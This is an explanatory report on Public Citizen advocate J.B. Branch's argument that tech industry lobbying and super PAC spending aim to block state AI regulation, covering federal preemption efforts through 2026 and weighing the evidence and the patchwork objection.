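# J.B. Branch's critique of Big Tech lobbying and industry influence over AI policy

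## J.B. Branch and the dispute over who may regulate AI

J.B. Branch directs work on federal AI policy at Public Citizen, a U.S. consumer advocacy group. Since 2025, Branch has argued that the largest technology companies spend heavily to block binding rules on AI while claiming to care about its safety. Binding rules are legal duties that a regulator, an attorney general or a court can enforce. Branch's term for the companies, Big Tech, also covers AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the dispute is over whether Congress should stop states from writing their own AI laws.

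Branch's *From Principles to Policy* (2025), testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services, describes Public Citizen as a national nonprofit founded in 1971 with more than one million members and supporters. The group campaigns for enforceable limits on corporate power, so it is a party to this dispute, and Branch's colleagues there compiled some of the figures Branch cites. Branch's title was Big Tech accountability advocate at the time of the testimony, in December 2025. Public Citizen's spring profile, *Get to Know J.B. Branch* (2026), gives the title as AI governance and technology policy counsel. By August 2026, Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center listed Branch as director of federal AI governance and technology policy.

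Branch's subjects have changed less than Branch's job titles. They include AI accountability, data privacy, oversight of online platforms and children's online safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *J.B. Branch*. Before joining Public Citizen, Branch helped build Louisiana's automated expungement system, which removes certain criminal records from public view. At the time of the spring 2026 profile, Branch was pressing Congress to end federal use of Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI. Asked in the profile for one change to make to technology policy with a magic wand, Branch chose stronger enforcement by both federal and state governments.

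### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can displace all or part of a state statute, depending on how it drafts the federal law. Congress can set a floor of minimum protections that states may exceed, or a ceiling that bars states from going further.

Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. If that rule were a floor, California could require reports within three days, and companies operating there would have to meet the shorter deadline. If it were a ceiling, the federal duty would be the same, but the 15-day deadline would apply everywhere and California's three-day law would have no force.

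A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years, and it need not impose any federal duty. Under a moratorium, California's three-day rule would lapse, and nobody would have to report anything unless Congress separately passed a 15-day rule. Branch objected in December 2025 that Republicans were using preemption "not as a floor for protection, but as a ceiling for accountability", and that they had offered no meaningful alternative to the state laws they wanted to remove.

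### The federal attempts, from May 2025 to June 2026

The first attempt came in May 2025, when the House budget bill included a ten-year moratorium. A revision in June cut it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips.

Branch sees that vote as a bipartisan rebuke that should have ended the debate. But the 99 senators in the majority included almost every Republican, and Republican leaders were trying again within five months. The vote shows that hardly anyone would defend that provision in that bill, but it is much weaker evidence of how many senators would accept some other form of preemption.

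In November President Trump publicly urged Congress to revive the effort. Republican lawmakers began circulating new language, this time for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Branch objected partly to the procedure, because a late insertion into a military bill would have overridden state civil rights and child safety laws without hearings or public debate. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, announced that the measure would stay out of the bill. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* describes opposition from state lawmakers of both parties, parents, faith leaders and unions. The bill text then appeared without a moratorium, while Trump prepared what he called a "ONE RULE" executive order, according to StateScoop's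 *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*.

When Branch testified on 10 December 2025, he had a leaked draft of such an order, which he called an illegal misuse of executive power. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 the next day. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California had the most at stake because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

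Because an executive order is not a statute, this one did not by itself void any state law. The task force has to win in court, while the funding condition works by putting pressure on states. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote in an op-ed four days after the signing that the president has no constitutional authority to "eliminate" state laws. Colorado shows why the pressure may still matter. The Justice Department and xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a version built around notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The order of events does not prove that the lawsuits caused Colorado to retreat.

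The White House meanwhile set out what it wanted from Congress in a legislative framework of 20 March 2026. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This is the main principled argument for preemption, since a model built in one state is used in all of them, and one state's rules on how to build it therefore bind people who never voted for its legislators. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that the framework would still leave states free to enforce generally applicable child-protection laws, including against AI-generated abuse material.

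On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws for three years, but only where they governed model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's early objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

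### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws as a class. Over seven weeks, the June draft's sponsors reworked its commerce-related parts and narrowed its preemption, according to a release on Capitol Releases. They introduced the revised bill as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

The new bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to publish and comply with a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit, and report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Penalties would run up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opt in could enforce them. In exchange, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary*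 (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names frontier-safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. The bill would leave in place generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing rules.

The bill as introduced would stop states from going further than federal law, but only in a narrow area, and it would impose enforceable duties of its own. It therefore does not fit Branch's complaint in December 2025 that supporters of preemption had nothing to replace state law. Its sponsors make a case that a supporter of regulation could accept. Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", and Representative Scott Peters, another Democratic sponsor, preferred uniform safety rules to a fifty-state patchwork (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER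 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). "Patchwork" is the usual word for the supposed tangle of differing state laws that a company operating nationwide must obey.

Critics objected to the timing of the trade. Brad Carson, president of ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, pointed out that preemption would begin at once, while the private market of safety assessors the bill relies on would take years to set up. He also objected that the preemption had no end date. The June draft limited preemption to three years, so the July bill goes further in duration, though it reaches fewer laws.

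The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated version that calls for "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast. This is close to what Branch had asked for eleven months earlier. It also gives up much of the single standard that Trahan had advertised in July, because companies would again have to track whichever states chose to go further. The full text had not been published when Targeted News Service carried the announcement, and much will depend on who decides what "more protective" means. For example, a state law might demand faster incident reports from fewer companies, and it is not obvious whether that would count as more protective.

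The annual defense bill looks less important to the dispute than it did a year ago. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the AI provisions in this year's committee versions include autonomous weapons policy and procurement. Broadband Breakfast's survey of preemption efforts at the end of November does not mention the bill. Lawmakers could still try to add preemption to it, given how late the 2025 attempt came.

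The midterm elections changed the prospects for federal AI legislation more than any draft bill did. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats won both chambers and will take control when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), and Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that they cannot wait until 2028 to act.

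Trump keeps the veto, however, and the executive branch can continue its efforts without Congress. The Justice Department's task force still exists. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would be "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard is now possible. A blanket moratorium has little chance in the new Congress, where the main open question is whether a federal law on frontier models would set a minimum standard that states could exceed or a limit on what they could require.

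### Branch's argument

Branch does not set the critique out in numbered steps, but put in order it runs as follows.

1. AI is harming people now, through election deepfakes, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, automated discrimination, workplace surveillance and large-scale fraud.
2. States have passed laws against such harms, often with votes from both parties, while Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.
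3. The AI industry spends heavily on politics to stop the states.
4. The reasons for stopping them are weak, above all the claims that a patchwork is unworkable and that regulation would cost the country its lead in AI.
5. The industry's voluntary commitments, meaning safety promises that a company makes and can withdraw without legal penalty, are no substitute for law.

Therefore Congress should set a binding federal floor and leave states free to go further.

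The next section, on industry lobbying and election spending, tests premise 3 and Branch's claim that the successive attempts at preemption form one strategy. The section on the patchwork tests premise 4, and the section on voluntary commitments tests premise 5.

Premises 1 and 2 are the least contested. Branch's sources for the first include an FBI alert about criminals using generative AI for financial fraud, which is good evidence that the harm occurs but doesn't show how much state laws reduce it. The second premise still holds in December 2026, although Colorado has since weakened its best-known law. Branch also cites a Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but respondents could agree with that and still want only the federal government to set them.

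Branch's argument as a whole has the same gap. Present harm and unreliable promises are reasons for someone to write binding rules, but they support a strict federal ceiling as much as a floor. Industry spending does not close the gap, because companies can pay to promote a sound argument as easily as a bad one. The spending can help explain why Congress has not acted, and it can give lawmakers a reason to check the industry's claims before relying on them. The case for leaving states free to go further therefore rests mostly on their record so far and on the weakness of the patchwork objection. Someone who accepts all of Branch's claims about harm and broken promises, but thinks fifty sets of rules for the same model would be unworkable, could consistently prefer the FRONTIER Act as first introduced.

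## Industry lobbying and election spending as evidence of influence

In the December 2025 testimony, Branch called the moratorium, the defense-bill attempt and the leaked executive order "an intentional Republican strategy backed by Big Tech political spending" and said that all of it was "at the behest of the AI industry". That charge assumes that technology companies spend heavily on politics, that they do so to stop AI rules, and that the spending works. Each claim needs its own evidence, because companies could spend heavily against AI rules without influencing policy.

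The links between the three attempts are fairly well documented. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had tried to pass the moratorium, said in September 2025 that it was "not at all dead", according to a Politico article that Branch cites. In November, White House AI adviser David Sacks and Representative Steve Scalise led the drive to use the defense bill, and tech lobbyists also pressed lawmakers for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Claypool's *Robo-Trump* (2025) points out that the draft executive order would have given Sacks, himself an AI investor, a central role in choosing which state laws to challenge.

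Branch presents the order as a last resort after Congress had refused twice. But the draft leaked in November, while the defense-bill effort was still alive, so the White House was pursuing both at once. That looks more like coordination than a series of fallbacks would. The White House was the one coordinating, though, and Trump and Sacks may have wanted preemption regardless of industry spending.

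### Who gave the $764.5 million

Branch's main figure for industry money is $764.5 million in political spending over 2024 and 2025. Branch attributed it to "large tech or electronic companies" and said that over 75% went to Republican candidates and that 46% came from Elon Musk.

The $1.1 billion figure comes from *Robo-Trump*, a Public Citizen report by Branch's colleague Rick Claypool. Claypool combined data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, with news reports of donations pledged for 2025. Twelve of the thirteen entries in his table are individuals or couples. The only company is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, at $1 million, or about 0.1% of the total. Public Citizen's press release, *$1.1 Billion in Big Tech Political Spending* (2025), correctly attributes the money to "executives and investors".

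It matters whether political spending comes from a company or a billionaire, because a company's spending is usually about its business, while a billionaire's may be about anything. Musk, who spent $351 million, owned an AI company but also had many other reasons to care who won the 2024 election. Jeffrey and Janine Yass, who spent $116 million, are on the list because of an investment in ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

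Branch's figure of "over 75 percent" for the Republican share is also a little high. Donors whom Claypool labels Republican gave $567.6 million, or 74% of the total, so the press release's "nearly three-quarters" is right. More importantly, the label describes each donor's overall lean, so the percentage doesn't measure gifts to Republican candidates. Without Musk, the Republican share drops to 52%. Donors labeled Democratic, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, gave $103 million.

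Claypool's separate lobbying table is better evidence about companies. Electronics and internet businesses spent $314 million on federal lobbying in the first three quarters of 2025, second only to the pharmaceutical industry's $341 million. Meta spent $19.8 million and Amazon $14 million. These sums cover all the companies' federal lobbying, including on taxes and trade, so they don't show how much was spent on AI issues.

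### Counting AI lobbyists

A second Public Citizen study comes closer to answering that question. For *Generative Influence*, published two months after Branch testified, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. About 90% of the lobbyists they found for 2025 had mentioned AI itself.

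| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal lobbyists | 12,663 | 13,699 | +8% |
| Lobbyists reporting AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 | +168% |
| Lobbyist-client relationships | 1,672 | 6,110 | +265% |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 | +237% |

A lobbyist-client relationship is one lobbyist working for one client. A lobbyist with five clients whose disclosures each mention AI at some point in 2025 adds one to the count of 3,570 lobbyists and five to the count of 6,110 relationships. Tanglis and O'Grady count each pairing once a year, so the lobbyist adds five relationships if all five clients stay for the whole year, and six if one leaves in June and another replaces it.

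Both counts are valid, but the 265% increase measures relationships between lobbyists and clients, not the number of people lobbying on AI. The number of people rose by 168%, and the average number of AI clients per person rose from about 1.3 to 1.7. The study's finding that 82% of the activity was corporate is also a share of relationships (5,016 of 6,110), not of people.

A keyword search misses some lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of a filing that describes lobbying on data centers as "energy infrastructure." Federal disclosures also leave out lobbying in state capitals, which is a serious gap in a dispute about state law.

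The search overstates some lobbying because it counts a lobbyist who mentions AI in one line of one filing the same as a lobbyist who works on nothing else. Tanglis and O'Grady note that the people they counted work on many issues. Software and services companies accounted for only about 30% of the corporate activity. That figure somewhat understates the technology industry's share, because the classification puts Meta and Google under media, but the study still finds most of the activity outside the traditional tech sector. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91. Walmart and the American Hospital Association each had 28.

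Disclosure forms also don't require clients to say which side they are on. Anduril, which makes military drones, had 35 AI lobbyists, some of whom were presumably seeking contracts rather than weaker rules. The count therefore shows that AI has become a major subject of lobbying, mostly by businesses, but it can't show how many of those businesses oppose regulation.

OpenSecrets supplied the totals for all federal lobbyists. It also published its own reports of growing AI lobbying in 2023 and 2024, so the evidence for the upward trend doesn't come only from Public Citizen's search. Tanglis and O'Grady calculate that AI would have placed fourth in OpenSecrets' 2025 ranking of lobbying subjects, ahead of defense, but they concede that the comparison is imperfect because OpenSecrets uses the broad categories on the forms, while they searched the free text.

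### The super PACs

Election spending is clearer evidence of motive, because the groups behind it state their goals. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest in AI, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. An offshoot, Build American AI, runs issue ads for federal rather than state regulation, according to *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (Axios, 2025). Branch's claim that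 industry figures spend money to stop state AI rules is close to what the group says about itself.

OpenAI has tried to distance itself from the group, which has annoyed The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign organization that stresses Brockman's role in founding the group. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which works on election law, filed a complaint alleging that two affiliated super PACs had used shell companies to hide their spending (Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026)).

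The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic was its only disclosed donor as of April, and the nonprofit does not have to name the others, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By the end of June it said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that none of it goes to elections, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The condition may matter less than it appears to, since a restricted gift can free up other money for campaigns.

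Branch appears to have made no public statement about either network. Lisa Gilbert, Public Citizen's co-president, made the group's statement on Leading the Future in August 2025. Gilbert said technology companies had learned from the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign that big spending "pays off in lax regulation and faster-moving legislation" (Public Citizen's *Money in Politics Reforms Have Never Been More Necessary*). Branch's closest remark is about lobbying. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, from August 2026, Branch accused companies including OpenAI and Anthropic of "spending millions for their lobbyists" to weaken or block safeguards.

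### What the money bought in 2026

Gilbert's prediction did not hold up well in the elections. The two AI networks spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures Stan takes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. They had raised over $200 million by July, according to CNBC (2026). Some of the difference was still unspent, and some went to other work, such as Public First Action's $15 million project to win conservative support for safeguards (Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

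More than a quarter of the $79 million went to one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Public First, which wanted more regulation, spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting an opponent of regulation nominated.

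After that, the industry largely avoided close contests. Sledge found, using federal records up to late October, that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Claypool told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI products that "no one asked for". Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most on any competitive race in November, to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In October, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

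Win rates are a poor guide to influence, since a super PAC can raise its rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked instead at competitive races, and found that candidates backed by crypto or AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve called by the morning after the election. That record is mostly crypto's, however, as crypto supplied about $170 million of the $250 million that the two industries spent (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

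An industry that loses elections may still influence the people who win them. In May 2026, Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The endorsements make more sense as an attempt to win goodwill than to fill Congress with opponents of rules. Goldstein (2026) reported in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* that some members of the commission drafting the plan had received outsized support from industry super PACs. With Democrats about to take control of Congress, those relationships could matter more than the South Carolina result. However, a super PAC looking for influence will support lawmakers who already seem likely to write the rules, and those lawmakers might have written the same plan without its help.

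### OpenAI and California's chatbot rules

Branch also argues that companies help write the state bills meant to restrain them. California has a well-documented example, though it involves a ballot measure rather than a bill.

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users with suicidal thoughts and to remind users every three hours that they are talking to AI. Newsom also vetoed a different bill written by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and the group then proposed a ballot measure with similar provisions. In December OpenAI proposed a competing measure that mirrored SB 243, according to CalMatters (2026). Steve Padilla, the state senator behind SB 243, accused the company of copying his law to "freeze future efforts" to go further (Senator Padilla's office). In January 2026 OpenAI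 and Common Sense merged their proposals.

James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said of the merged measure, "We wrote this initiative to protect kids," and pointed to its independent safety audits and enforcement by the state attorney general. Opponents wrote in a coalition letter that EPIC publicized that a company with OpenAI's record on teenage suicides "does not get to write the rules". They objected that the protections were too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue.

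OpenAI helped shape the proposal by introducing a rival measure, which gave Common Sense a reason to negotiate. But the result was stricter than OpenAI's first version, at least on audits, so the episode looks more like bargaining than capture. The best argument against the proposal is that its narrow protections could have lasted a long time, because a voter-approved measure is harder for legislators to change than an ordinary law.

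Evidence from other states is more suggestive but less direct. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found chatbot bills with similarly worded exemptions for industry, and Google had publicly supported the versions in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors responded to questions about who wrote the exemptions.

It is normal for outsiders to help draft bills. Public Citizen offers lawmakers model AI bills and helps tailor them to each state (Public Citizen's *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers*). AI safety groups registered lobbyists in Nebraska days before a Republican introduced a safety bill there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. If a company's help with drafting discredited a bill, Public Citizen's help would too. The important questions are whether the company's contribution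 weakens the duties in the bill and whether the public can see who contributed it.

### Does the spending work?

The most obvious evidence against Branch is the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium. AI companies had lobbied for the moratorium, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* describes. Five months later, preemption failed again in the defense bill. It is hard to see why Congress would refuse the industry twice in one year if hundreds of millions of dollars had bought Congress's support.

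Branch's allies can reply that the industry wants inaction. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". On this view, the industry doesn't need to win votes, because companies avoid federal AI rules as long as Congress passes nothing.

This reply is only partly right, because inaction in Congress spares companies a federal law but also leaves in place the state laws that Leading the Future wants Congress to override. Preempting them requires Congress to act. Since 2025, the industry has avoided binding federal rules but failed to get rid of the state ones. Its main success, Trump's executive order, did not need a vote in Congress.

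Congressional gridlock is also a simpler explanation for the missing federal law. Branch's own testimony refers to the "currently polarized and paralyzed congressional process", and a Congress in that state would struggle to pass a comprehensive AI law even if no company had hired a lobbyist. Lobbying may still have made a law harder to pass, but the absence of one doesn't show how much harder.

Another objection is that industry money funds both sides. Anthropic, which Branch counts as Big Tech, has funded a group that campaigns for safeguards. This weakens any claim that the industry as a whole pays to stop regulation, but the concern about private money remains. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among donors who gave over $180 million, and objects to a small group of rich companies and people dominating the debate, whichever policy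 they prefer. That is a reasonable complaint about democracy, but it differs from Branch's. A company can also want safeguards in one area and favors in another. Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025.

Defenders of lobbying also point out that lawmakers need technical information, and that companies have much of it. Some of those 3,570 lobbyists will have stopped Congress from writing rules that made no sense. But because businesses account for 82% of the activity, lawmakers will hear about the costs of regulation far more often than about the harms it might prevent.

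Spending totals can't show that the money changed policy. Internal emails or a bill's drafting history could show that lawmakers adopted a company's wording. Researchers could also look for sitting members who changed position after a super PAC supported or threatened them, and compare them with similar members whom it left alone. The 99–1 vote is useless for this purpose, because senators with and without industry support voted the same way. Roll calls also leave out bills that legislators never introduced for fear that a super PAC would target them as one did Alex Bores. A closely divided vote in the new Congress on whether states may pass stricter AI laws than the federal one would be a much better test, particularly if some of the members whom Leading the Future supported had taken a public position before it spent money on their races.

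## The claim that state laws form an unworkable patchwork

In April 2026 the opinion service InsideSources published a pair of op-eds on whether Congress should override state AI laws. Branch argued against it, and Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, argued for it. In *Congress must embrace sensible federal guidelines*, Steidler called fifty sets of state rules on AI development "Threat No. 1 to AI". Hundreds of state proposals would make developers report how their models work, how they tested them and how much energy they use. Steidler grants that the largest companies can afford to comply, but says small and mid-size firms would be harmed because the same legal bill takes a bigger share of their revenue.

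Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had made the argument more fully to a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025). He argued that states define terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision" differently, so a company has to check each state's law to learn whether it applies. Thierer also objected to the power of the biggest states: "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." If every company has to build its products to California's rules, a state that prefers lighter rules can't really try them. Thierer quoted three Democratic governors who had publicly worried about a patchwork. Two of them, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York, have since signed major AI laws.

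Representatives Obernolte and Trahan gave a different reason for their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act. They wrote in an op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." This is an argument for more regulation, since a resident of a state with no AI law has little protection. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the draft, instead warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in a release from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

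The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that federal finances would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress preempted state AI laws. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Almost the whole estimate therefore depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute.

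### Branch's reply

Branch made most of the reply in *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, Public Citizen's May 2025 statement to another House subcommittee, and extended it in the 2026 op-ed *AI needs rules -- and states cannot be forced to wait*. The reply has four premises.

1. Large AI companies can afford to comply. They have huge legal and engineering staffs and already adapt their products to foreign laws.
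2. They don't need fifty versions of a product, because they build to the strictest major state standard, often California's, and use it nationwide. Branch's example is the California Consumer Privacy Act.
3. AI companies have thrived under state laws. In May 2025 Branch listed OpenAI's valuation as $300 billion and Anthropic's as $61.5 billion.
4. Preemption without federal rules leaves a vacuum, in which state attorneys general and victims lose their means of holding companies to account.

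Branch also called the "AI arms race" with China "manufactured" and used the lobbying figures above to argue that companies help shape the state laws they complain about. Steidler has conceded the first premise, so the two disagree about the other three premises and about small firms.

### When building to the strictest rule works

Suppose a company offers one chatbot in three states, A, B and C. All three have rules on reminders and risk reports, but only A and B have rules on proof of age.

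| Subject | State A | State B | State C | Can one product comply everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding users that they are talking to AI | Every three hours | Every two hours | Every hour | Yes, with hourly reminders |
| Yearly report on risks | On A's form, with A's definitions | On B's form, with B's definitions | On C's form, with C's definitions | Yes, but the company writes three reports |
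| Proof of a user's age | Keep a copy of the ID for a year | Delete the ID within a day | No rule | No |

The reminder rules differ only in strictness, so Branch's second premise holds for them. None of the reporting rules is the strictest, so the company has to meet all three, and its costs rise with each new state. Obeying State A's ID rule means breaking the law in State B, so the company has to run two systems or leave one of the states.

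CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, says conflicts like the last one already exist. At a panel on 1 December 2026, he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of EPIC replied that a strong federal law could set the common standard, and ordinary conflict preemption would remove state rules that directly contradict it. That would not be enough for the ID rules in the table, because conflict preemption does not resolve conflicts between two states' laws when there is no federal rule on the issue. Congress would need its own rule on keeping IDs, which it could write without touching any other state AI law.

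Contradictory state rules would do the most damage in model development, because training a separate model for one state would be very expensive. But so far, the state laws on frontier models differ mostly in strictness. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. All three states require large developers to publish similar safety frameworks. Only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. A developer that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor would meet most of the three states' requirements, apart from some duplicate paperwork.

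OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has even presented this similarity as an advantage. In July 2026 he described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which aligned state laws establish a national standard before Congress acts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). That strategy is hard to reconcile with the view that state regulation of frontier models is already unworkable.

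However, if companies across the country build to California's standard, as the second premise holds, then Thierer is right that California makes policy for people who can't vote there. Branch can reply that those people get stronger protection, but they didn't choose it, and some would have preferred cheaper or less restricted products.

Congress has sometimes taken Thierer's side. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, describe a 2014 Vermont law that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that overrode it. They argue that preemption makes sense when a state's rule is an outlier, has real flaws and is likely to become the national standard. In September 2025 they thought Colorado's AI Act arguably met the first two conditions but not the third. Colorado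 has since replaced the Act.

Car emissions regulation is a better precedent for Branch's argument. California regulated emissions first, and when Congress overrode state rules in 1967, it let California seek waivers to keep its own. Manufacturers found they could manage two standards, but not more.

How much California's influence matters also depends on what its laws demand. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that by June 2026 the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, had become law. Thierer's objection would be much stronger if a state passed something like SB 1047, the tougher California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

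### Small firms and the privacy precedent

Branch says that many companies extended California's privacy standard to the whole country, but the op-ed cites no study and doesn't estimate how many did. Aalok Mehta of CSIS criticized Trump's executive order in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, but conceded that the patchwork of state privacy and data breach laws imposes a significant burden, which falls disproportionately on small businesses and startups. Mehta gives no figures either. Both accounts could be true, because a company can adopt California's rules everywhere and still pay lawyers to follow dozens of other legislatures.

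The company valuations Branch listed in May 2025 can't show whether differing state laws are unworkable for small firms, because the smallest company on the list, the search startup Perplexity, was worth $14 billion.

Branch could reply better by citing the text of the state laws. California's frontier law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework. Neither rule applies to a startup that builds an app on another company's model. Smaller developers that train frontier models have some lighter duties, but few small firms could pay for training at that scale.

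Small firms are more exposed to laws on the use of AI. Colorado's original act, for example, put duties on businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, housing or health care. But Steidler mainly wants preemption limited to model development, which would leave most laws on use in place. It would mostly relieve the large developers that Steidler says can already pay.

### High valuations and the race with China

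"If state regulations were truly unmanageable, the industry would not be surging," Branch wrote in the May 2025 statement. The valuations are good evidence that state laws had not already crippled the industry, but weak evidence that such laws are harmless, because few of the demanding ones had begun to apply. Branch named Colorado as a place where AI startups succeeded under comprehensive regulation, but the state's AI Act never took effect. California's frontier law came into force only around the start of 2026.

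A high valuation also can't show what a company would have been worth under different laws, and a startup that never launched has no valuation. Comparing how many AI firms start up or withdraw products in states with and without a particular law would be more informative.

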